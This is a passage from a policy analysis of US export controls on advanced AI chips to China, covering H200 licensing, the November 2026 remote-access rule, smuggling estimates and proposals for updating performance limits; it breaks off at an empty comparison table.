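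Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to America before shipping them to China, and the US government collects a 25% tariff on them when they arrive. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government taxes the chips as imports.

The cap is larger than it may seem because it counts sales since a chip's launch, so it doesn't fall when American buyers move to newer chips. McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, cites estimates that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, which would allow 1 million for China. He thinks the rule might also allow another million H100s. But *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the American AI policy institute IAPS, interprets the tariff's criteria as covering only the H200 and MI325X. CNAS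 (2026) estimated the total at almost 900,000 H200-equivalents.

McGuire calculated that a million H200s would increase the AI computing power installed in China in 2026 by 250%, compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. This implies Chinese output equal to about 400,000 H200s. Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei, with other Chinese makers added, comes to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and an H200 has the same computing power as an H100. On those figures the increase would be

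1 million / 1.1 million ≈ 91%.

That is much less than 250%, but China would still get almost twice as much new computing power.

### What "13 times more powerful" compares

McGuire also writes that the rule allows chips 13 times more powerful than BIS permitted before. He doesn't show the calculation, but the likely one divides the new limit by the lowest threshold in the 2023 rule:

21,000 / 1,600 ≈ 13.

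But that threshold applied only to dense chips, and the H20 was above it. A Chinese company choosing between actual Nvidia products would compare

H200 / H20 = 15,832 / 2,368 ≈ 6.7.

Even this ratio overstates the gain when a model writes an answer for a single user, because the H200's memory is only 20% faster than the H20's. The figure of 13 also compares chips that China could buy freely with chips that still need a licence.

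### Can China nearly match these chips?

The first premise of the case for selling is that an export control is outdated once China can nearly match the product it restricts. This applies fairly well to the H20, because Huawei's Ascend 910C has more than five times the H20's computing power, although its memory is slower.

ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank, argued that blocking the H20 "goes too far". It pointed to Nvidia's expected $5.5 billion loss and to the opening the block would give Chinese competitors. But it also described the H20 as comparable to the H100, which has more than six times as much computing power. If the two were comparable, that would be a reason to keep blocking the H20.

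The premise is weaker for the H200. The 910C arguably comes close on paper, with 79% of the H200's computing power, but Huawei built most of its 910Cs from Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. Their successor, the Ascend 950, has only half the H200's computing power. Each H200 also carries six stacks of HBM3E, so a million H200s would bring China six million stacks that it can neither make in volume nor legally import separately.

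The Hudson Institute objects that Nvidia's leading chips are far more powerful than Huawei's best and that the gap is growing. This is good evidence against selling Nvidia's newest chips, but weaker evidence against selling the H200, which is two generations old.

The larger problem is that as long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an imported H200 doesn't take a sale from it and only gives China more computing power. Imports might still hold down Huawei's prices and leave it less money for research. But they wouldn't take many customers from Chinese chipmakers until those companies had chips to spare, and a shortage of memory will probably prevent that for another year or two.

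The argument for selling the H20 and H200 to China may have come too early. It would be stronger around 2028, if Chinese memory production grows as planned and Huawei has to compete for buyers.

### Keeping Chinese developers on American software

Lutnick's remark about addiction refers to software. Most AI companies write programs that depend on Nvidia's CUDA. To move to Huawei's chips, a company has to adapt and retest its programs and retrain its engineers. Each sale of Nvidia chips therefore makes the next one more likely. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

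Chinese companies do seem reluctant to switch. DeepSeek, for example, returned to Nvidia after having trouble with Ascend chips. But a company needs a reliable supplier as well as a good product, and Washington changed its policy on the H20 three times between April and August 2025. A Chinese company that had built everything on CUDA would have learned to keep a second option ready, much as YMTC did after the ZTE case.

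The leverage is also hard to use. Dependence gives Washington influence only if it can threaten to stop selling, and each threat makes Chinese companies want to depend less on Nvidia. Rhodium Group describes the case for selling as a bet that Chinese dependence will turn into strategic leverage. That could work if Washington used the threat once, at a decisive moment, but Washington has already changed the rules several times.

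Chinese companies can use American software even if Nvidia sells no chips in China, because those that rent Nvidia chips abroad still use CUDA.

Above all, the argument depends on Chinese companies deciding what to buy. Beijing has an interest in moving them all to Huawei's software together, even if each would prefer to stay with Nvidia, because the software improves as more people use it.

### Revenue and American research

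The third premise is that Nvidia and other American companies need Chinese revenue to pay for research. *Chips, China, and Choke Points* (2025), a law journal article, argues that the controls and American chip subsidies undermine their own security goals and risk devastating the American chip industry.

Nvidia's accounts no longer support this. Its revenue in the quarter ending 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. Licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion, or 2% of the total, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's operating expenses, which include all its research, were $9.2 billion. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, almost twelve times its licensed sales to China.

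Larger sales wouldn't change this much. Suppose Nvidia charges $25,000 for an H200. If every chip that BIS approved had been an H200 and had reached its buyer, Nvidia would have received about

880,000 × $25,000 = $22 billion.

Its revenue grew by almost that much between the second and third quarters alone. A lack of money isn't what limits its research.

The premise also conflicts with the January rule. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a sale to China mostly replaces a sale to someone else and brings in little extra money. A Chinese order brings in extra money only if Nvidia has spare memory and factory capacity, and it probably had very little in 2026, when memory was scarce everywhere.

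Some American toolmakers and smaller chip firms have more to lose, because they earn a much larger share of their revenue in China. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that when the United States restricted sales to a Chinese customer, the customer's American suppliers lost market value and bank lending, and then profits and jobs. This shows that the companies were harmed, but it is only indirect evidence that their research was. The finding also supports loosening limits on ordinary chips and machines more than it supports selling the H200.

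### How many chips reached China

Nvidia and AMD asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approved total is close to what CNAS thought the cap would allow, though this may be a coincidence.

The figures became public in November, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed the licence records in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The committee said that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible smuggling fronts to handle the sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to approve the chips faster.

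About 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%, were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as companies with ties to the Chinese military, although that listing doesn't by itself prevent BIS from granting a licence. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), McGuire calls it "astonishing" that these companies received over 30% of the chips sent to China. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries in the records are labelled "Approved, not shipped".

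Deliveries were slow. About ten Chinese companies had American permission by May, but none had received any chips. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that Washington had cleared up to 100,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent, and that each had received about 10,000.

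To protect Chinese chipmakers, Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest of the chips outside the mainland, and told them they could ship those to Hong Kong. American export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, but Beijing runs it as a separate customs area. Storing the chips there could therefore satisfy both governments.

Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. This is hard to square with Nvidia's accounts. If its $2.4 billion of sales had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost

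$2.4 billion / 600,000 = $4,000,

far below any plausible price. Nvidia may not have counted most of the stored chips as sales yet, or the report may be too high. At $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, and some of those may be in Hong Kong too.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive since Huang's resignation the week before, said the company was no longer shipping H200s to China. She gave no reason. The January rule is still in force, and on 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions.

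### Did the sales slow the switch to Chinese chips?

With so few deliveries, the policy can't have slowed the switch much. If Chinese companies make 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and about 100,000 H200s reach the mainland, Chinese makers will supply

1.1 / (1.1 + 0.1) ≈ 92%

of the new computing power. This leaves out AMD's chips, smuggled chips and everything that Chinese companies rent abroad. It isn't directly comparable with Eye on China's figure of 41% for 2025, which measures how much of its own demand China met. But it fits the judgement of James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia and that Chinese chips had already cornered the market.

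If Beijing let the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong into the mainland, the Chinese share would fall to about 61%. So Beijing can hold the H200s in reserve. It can admit a few when its AI companies badly need computing power and keep them out when Huawei has chips to sell, which is nearly the opposite of what Lutnick intended.

This shows that Washington can't make Chinese companies dependent on American chips by itself. Large, steady sales might still have kept them dependent, but nobody has tried that since 2022.

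The attempt also delayed other export controls. By July 2026 BIS had added no Chinese company to the Entity List since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee. Reuters reported that officials had held back listings for more than 100 companies, including DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, to avoid tension with Beijing. The delay gave CXMT more time to buy machines for making HBM.

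### Rhodium Group's scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group's December 2026 note compares two courses Washington could take. In the first, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through the large American cloud companies. In the second, the government enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times more computing power is installed in the United States than Chinese companies can use.

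| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese output grows slowly | 2030, if Chinese output grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed sales | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a bigger lead in every column. But people who favour sales think strict controls make Chinese output grow fast, so testing their view means comparing managed sales under slow Chinese growth with strict enforcement under fast growth. The American lead in 2030 is then fivefold in both cases, and strict enforcement gives a larger lead in 2027.

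If Rhodium's figures are roughly right, they are a serious problem for the dependence argument. Even if sales held back Chinese chipmakers as much as supporters of the sales hope, the United States would be no further ahead in 2030. It would benefit only later, once China's smaller chip industry mattered more than the computing power China had already gained. Anyone who expects AI to become decisive before 2030 should therefore prefer strict enforcement.

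These ratios are much lower than Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia makes about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI counts one year's production by the two companies, wherever the chips end up. Rhodium counts all installed computing power, including chips from earlier years, and its Chinese total includes imported chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

An example with invented numbers shows how far the two measures can differ. Suppose the United States has 20 units installed and Chinese companies can use 4, most of them foreign. The American lead is 5 times. The next year the United States adds 20 units and China adds 1, so the yearly ratio is 20, but the lead in installed computing power rises only to

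(20 + 20) / (4 + 1) = 8.

A large advantage in production therefore takes years to show up fully in the installed total. Shutting off smuggled and rented chips works faster, because it removes computing power that Chinese companies already use. That helps explain why strict enforcement raises the American lead in Rhodium's forecast from 6 times to 12 times as early as 2027.

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two courses, as Washington worries about Chinese retaliation and Trump's advisers gain and lose influence. Beijing would meanwhile keep replacing American chips.

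## Nvidia chips used by Chinese firms outside China

Chinese AI companies can use Nvidia's best chips without importing them, by renting computing power from a data centre in another country or buying the chips through a subsidiary there. Large-scale renting needed no licence until 19 November 2026, almost four years after Rasser and Wolf pointed out that no control covered it. Buying through a subsidiary has needed a licence since 2023, but sellers became unsure of this in May 2025, and BIS took a year to confirm the requirement.

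### Why renting was legal

A company in Shenzhen that rents chips in Malaysia sends data over a network and gets results back, while the chips stay in Malaysia. BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing power this way was not subject to its export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The opinion mattered little in 2009 because AI hardly depended on rented chips then.

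Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips outside China began to matter in October 2022, when they could no longer buy A100s but could still rent them. An investor said in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) that "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it".

One argument for letting Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad was that Washington could cut off access later, which it can't do with chips in a Chinese data centre. Rentals also brought revenue to American chipmakers and gave Chinese companies less reason to settle for Huawei's chips. These arguments weakened as Chinese companies used rented chips for more ambitious models. In the summer of 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

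### Why the rule took 47 months

Rasser and Wolf published their warning on 13 December 2022, and BIS's rule took effect 47 months later. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, came fairly close to closing the gap sooner. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. BIS could then have reviewed exports of these chips to Malaysian or Thai data centres, whoever rented them.

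BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster attributes this to protests from industry and allied governments. BIS promised a replacement but took eighteen months to produce one. Trade diplomacy probably contributed to the delay, since officials were also holding back additions to the Entity List to avoid tension with Beijing.

Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act. In January 2026 the data-centre company Introl told customers, in *BIS Export Policy Shift*, to expect legislation that would tighten cloud access. The act still wasn't law in November.

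The administration returned to the problem in August 2026, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that BIS had begun mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips. The need for such basic research suggests that BIS had paid little attention to the subject before. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described the planned controls as a cut-down version of the AI Diffusion Rule and said that companies might see them in September.

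American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. On 12 November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the remote access rule was nearly ready and could help the department answer its critics. BIS released the rule within days.

BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). This may mean that BIS had been one of the obstacles.

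The legal obstacle was smaller than it looked. The new rule restricts the shipment of chips to data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, so it doesn't need to treat renting as an export. In October 2022, BIS restricted goods bound for use in Chinese supercomputers, so it could probably have tried the same approach with rented chips then.

### Chinese subsidiaries

Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies wherever the buyer is, so it covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

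In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, to a different part of the regulations. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and companies couldn't tell whether the requirement still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains.

On 31 May 2026 BIS published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, which confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied. *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, an alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that the May 2025 announcement had never formally repealed anything. Some sellers may therefore have broken the law without realising it.

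BIS could have prevented a year of confusion by adding a sentence to its May 2025 announcement. During that year, subsidiaries of Chinese firms in places like Malaysia may have obtained chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin models, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Nobody has published a reliable count of these chips. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* reports that a single source told the South China Morning Post the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands.

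If subsidiaries of Chinese firms bought 200,000 Nvidia chips, each equivalent to three H100s on average, they gained the computing power of 600,000 H100s. That is about two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

BIS said in the guidance that genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules could keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice.

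### The November 2026 limit on rented computing

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries, or to their subsidiaries. Significant means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. Dividing by the TPP of each chip gives

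12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 / 54,000 ≈ 222 B300s.

At late-November prices, renting 222 B300s for a year would cost about $14 million. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026) calls the threshold low in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* and thinks it covers almost any AI data centre.

The limit still leaves room for useful work. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, in about 57 days. On 758 of them, the same run would take at least

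57 × 2,048 / 758 ≈ 154 days.

A Chinese company could therefore still train a model like V3 in about five months without its supplier needing a licence. It would struggle to train a leading 2026 model, which needs far more computing power.

The rule counts an operator's data centres as one if they share work and data over a network. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on both the threshold and this counting method before the public comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

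The control also still applies to a chip after its first sale. If a Thai operator buys 1,000 H100s for local customers and later rents them all to a Chinese AI company, the operator then needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand. The control covers an American chip inside a foreign-made server too, however small the chip's share of the server's value.

BIS exempts recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. It will judge licence applications for other uses case by case, without a presumption of denial. The rule could end most large-scale renting or just add paperwork, depending on how many licences BIS grants.

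Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat will worry operators that hope to buy Nvidia's next chips more than those that already have all the chips they want.

Because BIS wrote the limit as a fixed amount of computing, it will cover smaller and smaller customers as chips improve. If Nvidia's best chip goes on improving by 62% a year, then in three years it will take only about

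222 / 1.62³ ≈ 52

of them to reach the limit. A group of 52 chips may be ordinary equipment for a bank or a carmaker by then. The fault to watch for is therefore a limit that becomes too strict, as happened to the MTOPS limits of the 1990s.

### Five countries, foundries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there may end up with someone else. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

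Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part of the rule if the seller reports the shipments, so an American cloud company can still equip its data centres in Singapore. But the limit on supplying Chinese customers also applies to American companies' data centres abroad.

Under the rule, countries whose governments tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. BIS could also put companies in those countries on the Entity List.

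A separate part of the new rule covers chips that foundries make for other companies. Since January 2025 BIS has presumed that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the foundry or packaging company can show otherwise. The new rule removes some of the ways to show this when the designer is from a country that needs a licence for AI chips, a group that now includes the five countries. Companies on BIS's list of approved designers are not affected. Without this change, a firm that could no longer buy Nvidia's chips in Malaysia might have been able to design its own there and have them made in Taiwan.

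Finally, the rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. BIS never enforced that rule, but it stayed in the regulations for eighteen months after the agency disavowed it. The repeal leaves in place the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It also restores an earlier, narrower list of countries to which exports need a licence, and BIS has added the five to that list.

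BIS has in effect returned to part of the policy it abandoned in 2025. The old rule would have required licences for chips going to all five countries, but it did not restrict renting them. The new rule regulates rentals directly, without requiring licences for most of the world.

### How much computing is involved

BIS did not estimate how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Garcia Herrero writes that Chinese firms dominate the rental market in South-east Asia. Alibaba reportedly used Nvidia chips that another company ran for it at a data centre in Johor, southern Malaysia.

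Rhodium Group's forecast that strict enforcement would raise the American lead in computing power in 2027 from 7 times to 12 times allows a rough estimate. If the American total is the same in both cases, strict enforcement reduces what Chinese companies can use by

1 − 7/12 ≈ 42%.

This includes the effects of stopping smuggling and withdrawing the H200 licences, so limits on renting would account for only part of it.

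Chinese companies tried to rent more Nvidia chips abroad before the rule arrived. Reuters reported on 12 November that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in overseas capacity and that others had contacted data centres about reserving it. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the story relies on three unnamed sources. Moonshot was reportedly also looking for chips in Europe, according to Hess's *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (2026).

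This rush was less harmful than the earlier ones for memory and scanners, because a company can't store rented computing time the way it can store memory chips for years. If BIS refuses a licence in February, a contract signed in November may be worth very little.

For the same reason, the long delay did less lasting damage than an equally long delay on chipmaking machines. The rented chips never became part of China's own stock. Chinese companies keep only the models they trained on them and the experience their engineers gained. A subsidiary that bought its chips is in a stronger position because it can keep using them under the May guidance.

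### The scale of smuggling

Some chips also reach China illegally. The reported cases vary enormously in size, and the largest ones are hard to verify.

The smallest deal involves Moonshot. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) cites documents seen by Bloomberg that describe a deal to rent 32 B300 servers inside China, where sales of the chip are banned. Moonshot disputes the documents. A standard B300 server holds eight chips, so the deal would cover 256 chips, with about as much computing power as 870 H100s.

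In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had used thousands of smuggled chips to build a new model. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it far-fetched.

A much larger figure comes from the Megaspeed affair. The Information reported that Huang's ties to the former Megaspeed executive had enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. That is about 200,000 chips if each cost $35,000. But some of them may have stayed in South-east Asia for Chinese companies to use remotely, which wouldn't count as smuggling.

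Prices suggest that smugglers can't meet demand. The black-market price of a B300 rack in China rose to $2.8 million in November, according to Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026). Nvidia had just told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their business must come from customers outside China. With fewer chips to rent abroad, Chinese companies probably turned to the black market, and the November rule could push more of them there.

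### The expected effect on Chinese developers

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company said it expected the interval to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If development time depended only on computing power, a doubling would mean Moonshot gets at least half its computing from abroad. This estimate is crude, but it fits the company's search for chips in Thailand and Europe.

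The forecast assumes a complete cut-off. Moonshot could still rent below the limit, or its suppliers might get licences. Companies also have some reason to exaggerate the harm when they talk to American reporters while a rule is open for comment, although these sources spoke anonymously.

Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. It missed that date before the rule could have had much effect. One source blamed the delay on American companies' growing success in preventing distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. The source also said the new limits could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

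Chinese companies are losing two cheap ways of keeping up at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown comes from the chip rule. They may also find ways to build capable models with less computing power. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

### Doubts about enforcement and cost

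Customs officers can count chips when they are shipped but can't see who later uses them remotely. BIS mostly relies on chip sellers and data centres to identify their customers and those customers' ultimate owners. It also has to prove that a supplier had "knowledge" of the forbidden use, and the evidence will often be in a country where American investigators need the local government's help.

Malaysia has been fairly cooperative. It advised its data centres not to host or serve seven companies that Washington had blacklisted, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). However, the advice is not a ban, and Malaysia has a lot of business to lose.

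The rule may also face legal challenges. Morrison Foerster calls its claims about the legality of earlier arrangements to serve Chinese companies "contestable". Operators will have a reasonable defence if BIS tries to punish them for business that its own 2009 and 2014 opinions seemed to permit.

The cost falls mainly on countries that built data centres for Chinese customers. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Projects that depend on Chinese demand, and their lenders, are now at risk.

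Early prices suggest that owners of finished data centres will cope. Renting a B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November, a fall of 7%. Asian data centres were already looking for American customers for their spare capacity, according to Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026). If they succeed, the computing power that Chinese companies lose will go to their American competitors. Half-built projects are at greater risk, because a developer from one of the five countries now needs an American licence before it can install any advanced chips.

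## Rules for keeping the limits up to date

BIS wrote its November 2026 limit on rented computing as a fixed number, as it had its earlier chip limits. Fixed limits become outdated as chips improve. Officials and members of Congress have suggested revising limits on a set date, whenever a seller finds a gap, or by a formula tied to Chinese or American chips. BIS has also written some future increases into a rule in advance. These methods lead to very different results for the chips on sale in 2026.

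### A yearly review

In October 2023, when BIS closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell its A800 and H800 chips to China, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that the administration would update its chip rules "at least annually", according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*. A regular review makes officials look at the limits even when no new phone or scandal has drawn attention to them.

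Whether Raimondo kept the promise depends on what counts as an update. The next large set of rules came in December 2024, about six weeks late. It added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more machines but did not change the processor limits. BIS did not change its general policy on processors until January 2026, 27 months after the promise, when it loosened the policy.

A review doesn't oblige anyone to act on its findings. In the October 2023 rules, BIS asked cloud companies how it should deal with Chinese customers who rented restricted chips, but it didn't issue a rule on the subject until 37 months later.

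A yearly review would be slow even if it happened on time. Within about a month of the limit, Nvidia was selling the A800, which complied with it, so a review twelve months after the limit would have left the chip on sale for nearly a year. Buyers who know the review date can also stock up before it. Officials reviewed supercomputer limits often around 2000 without causing this problem, because they were raising the limits and buyers had no reason to stockpile.

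### Acting on each new chip

In December 2023, Raimondo also promised that if a chip was redesigned to get around the limit, she would control it the very next day. BIS can legally act almost that quickly, because it can tell a company by letter that a product needs a licence without first publishing a rule. It did this with Nvidia in August 2022 and April 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the foundry rule of January 2025, confirmed that such letters can also cover goods made abroad.

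BIS had the legal authority to restrict the H20, yet it took sixteen months to act. If officials decide case by case, they have to win the same argument each time against the seller's lobbyists and, often, their own trade negotiators. The threat of a restriction also deters sellers only if they believe it. Had BIS stopped the H20 within days, Nvidia would have had little reason to design another chip for China. Instead, Nvidia earned billions of dollars from the H20 before the restriction left it with a large loss on unsold stock.

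### A limit that follows China's best chip

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), wants the limit to move with Chinese production. In July 2025 the House Select Committee on China asked for a "floating technical benchmark", and on 25 August Moolenaar sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a fuller plan for a rolling threshold. American companies could sell chips up to marginally better than the best one China makes "at a commercially relevant scale". For each measure of performance, the limit would be

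L = C × (1 + m),

where C is the figure for the best Chinese chip and m is a small margin that Moolenaar leaves open. He names four measures, all of which BIS has used before: total processing performance (TPP), performance density, link speed and memory speed. The intelligence agencies would assess China's chips and output every year, and American cloud companies could rent Chinese customers chips up to the same limit.

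Moolenaar rejects limits tied to American chips because they would let China buy better hardware every year even if its own industry stood still. He also wants to prevent "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", so he would add a cap:

Chinese-made chips + chips sold to China ≤ 10% of the American total,

measured in computing power. Moolenaar had made a related point in June 2025 about a reported agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year. The House Select Committee on China letter argues that such a cap only looks fixed, because chips keep improving. If the best chip gains 62% a year, the same 500,000 chips carry more than four times as much computing power after three years.

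BIS already applies the rolling idea on a small scale. Since October 2023, it has presumed that it should approve licences for some goods going to Chinese chip factories and supercomputers if a foreign product outside American jurisdiction does the same job. This policy loosens as foreign substitutes appear, without BIS having to set a new technical limit.

A rolling threshold depends on good intelligence, and estimates of Chinese output have been poor. The Commerce Department projected that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while Epoch AI later put the number at 800,000. The estimates differ partly because many of those chips contained Taiwanese dies. Whether such chips count as Chinese also affects the formula. If officials had counted the Ascend 910C as a Chinese chip, the limit on computing power would have started from a TPP of about 12,500. When Huawei switched to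 the Ascend 950, made with Chinese dies, the limit would have fallen by more than a third, to 8,000 plus the margin, even though it was meant to rise.

Chinese officials could also influence the result by exaggerating Huawei's output if they wanted to import better chips, or by hiding it if they wanted to protect Huawei's market.

The cap might make the threshold irrelevant. In Rhodium Group's forecast, the United States currently has about six times as much computing power as Chinese companies can use, which puts China at

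1 / 6 ≈ 17%

of the American total. BIS would then have to refuse every sale, however weak the chip. But Rhodium counts rented and smuggled chips, which Moolenaar's formula doesn't clearly include. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours tight controls, quotes an Alibaba AI lead who thought the American advantage might be 10 to 100 times. On that estimate there could be plenty of room under the cap. Officials would need to agree on how to count before they could use it at all.

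### A limit that follows America's best chip

Moolenaar opposes a sliding scale and gives two examples: selling China the fourth-best American chip, or one with half the performance of the best. Jensen Huang favours something like a sliding scale.

American officials know what American companies sell, so this limit is much easier to calculate than Moolenaar's. It also gives sellers a predictable market. If the best chip doubles in computing power every 17 months and China may buy chips with a fraction f of its performance, China stays behind by

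17 × log₂(1/f) months.

At one half, that is 17 months. At one quarter, it is 34.

A sliding scale keeps China a constant distance behind the frontier, but it steadily adds to China's total computing power. It also ignores which chips China can make itself. If Huawei catches up, the limit may block chips no better than those China already has, and if Huawei falls behind, American companies will supply chips that China could get nowhere else.

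### A schedule written in advance

BIS can update a limit without another decision by scheduling the changes in advance, as it did in the foundry rule. For chips without HBM, that rule's threshold rises from 30 billion transistors to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. (BIS's explanation doesn't mention 2028, when the figure is presumably still 35 billion.) For chips with HBM, the threshold stays at 30 billion.

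BIS was probably leaving room for ordinary processors to grow. Raising the limit by a third over four years is far too slow to exempt the large AI chips, and chips with HBM get no increase because HBM is a sign that a chip was built for AI. The schedule lets companies plan years ahead, and nobody gains by stockpiling before a limit rises.

But even with a schedule, BIS would have to write a new rule if phone processors grew faster than it expected or if Huawei found a way to make a good AI chip with 39 billion transistors. The limit also has to stay in force. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it left doubt about whether the foundry rule still applied, because the two were intertwined. In *Moolenaar* (2026), the chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked BIS to confirm that foundries still had to check customers outside China. He warned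 that some in the industry might conclude otherwise and ship dies to another front company like Sophgo. BIS amended the foundry requirements in November 2026, which implies that it considers them in force.

### Four chips under four limits

The table applies four limits to the same chips. For the sliding scale, it sets the limit at half the computing power and memory speed of Nvidia's B300. For the rolling threshold, it assumes a limit 10% above the Ascend 950. It leaves out link speed, and it includes density only under the 2023 limit. The US government doesn't control sales of the Ascend 950, so the last row is for an American chip with the same performance.

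| Chip | 2023 limit | Half the best American chip | 10% above the Ascend 950 | January 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
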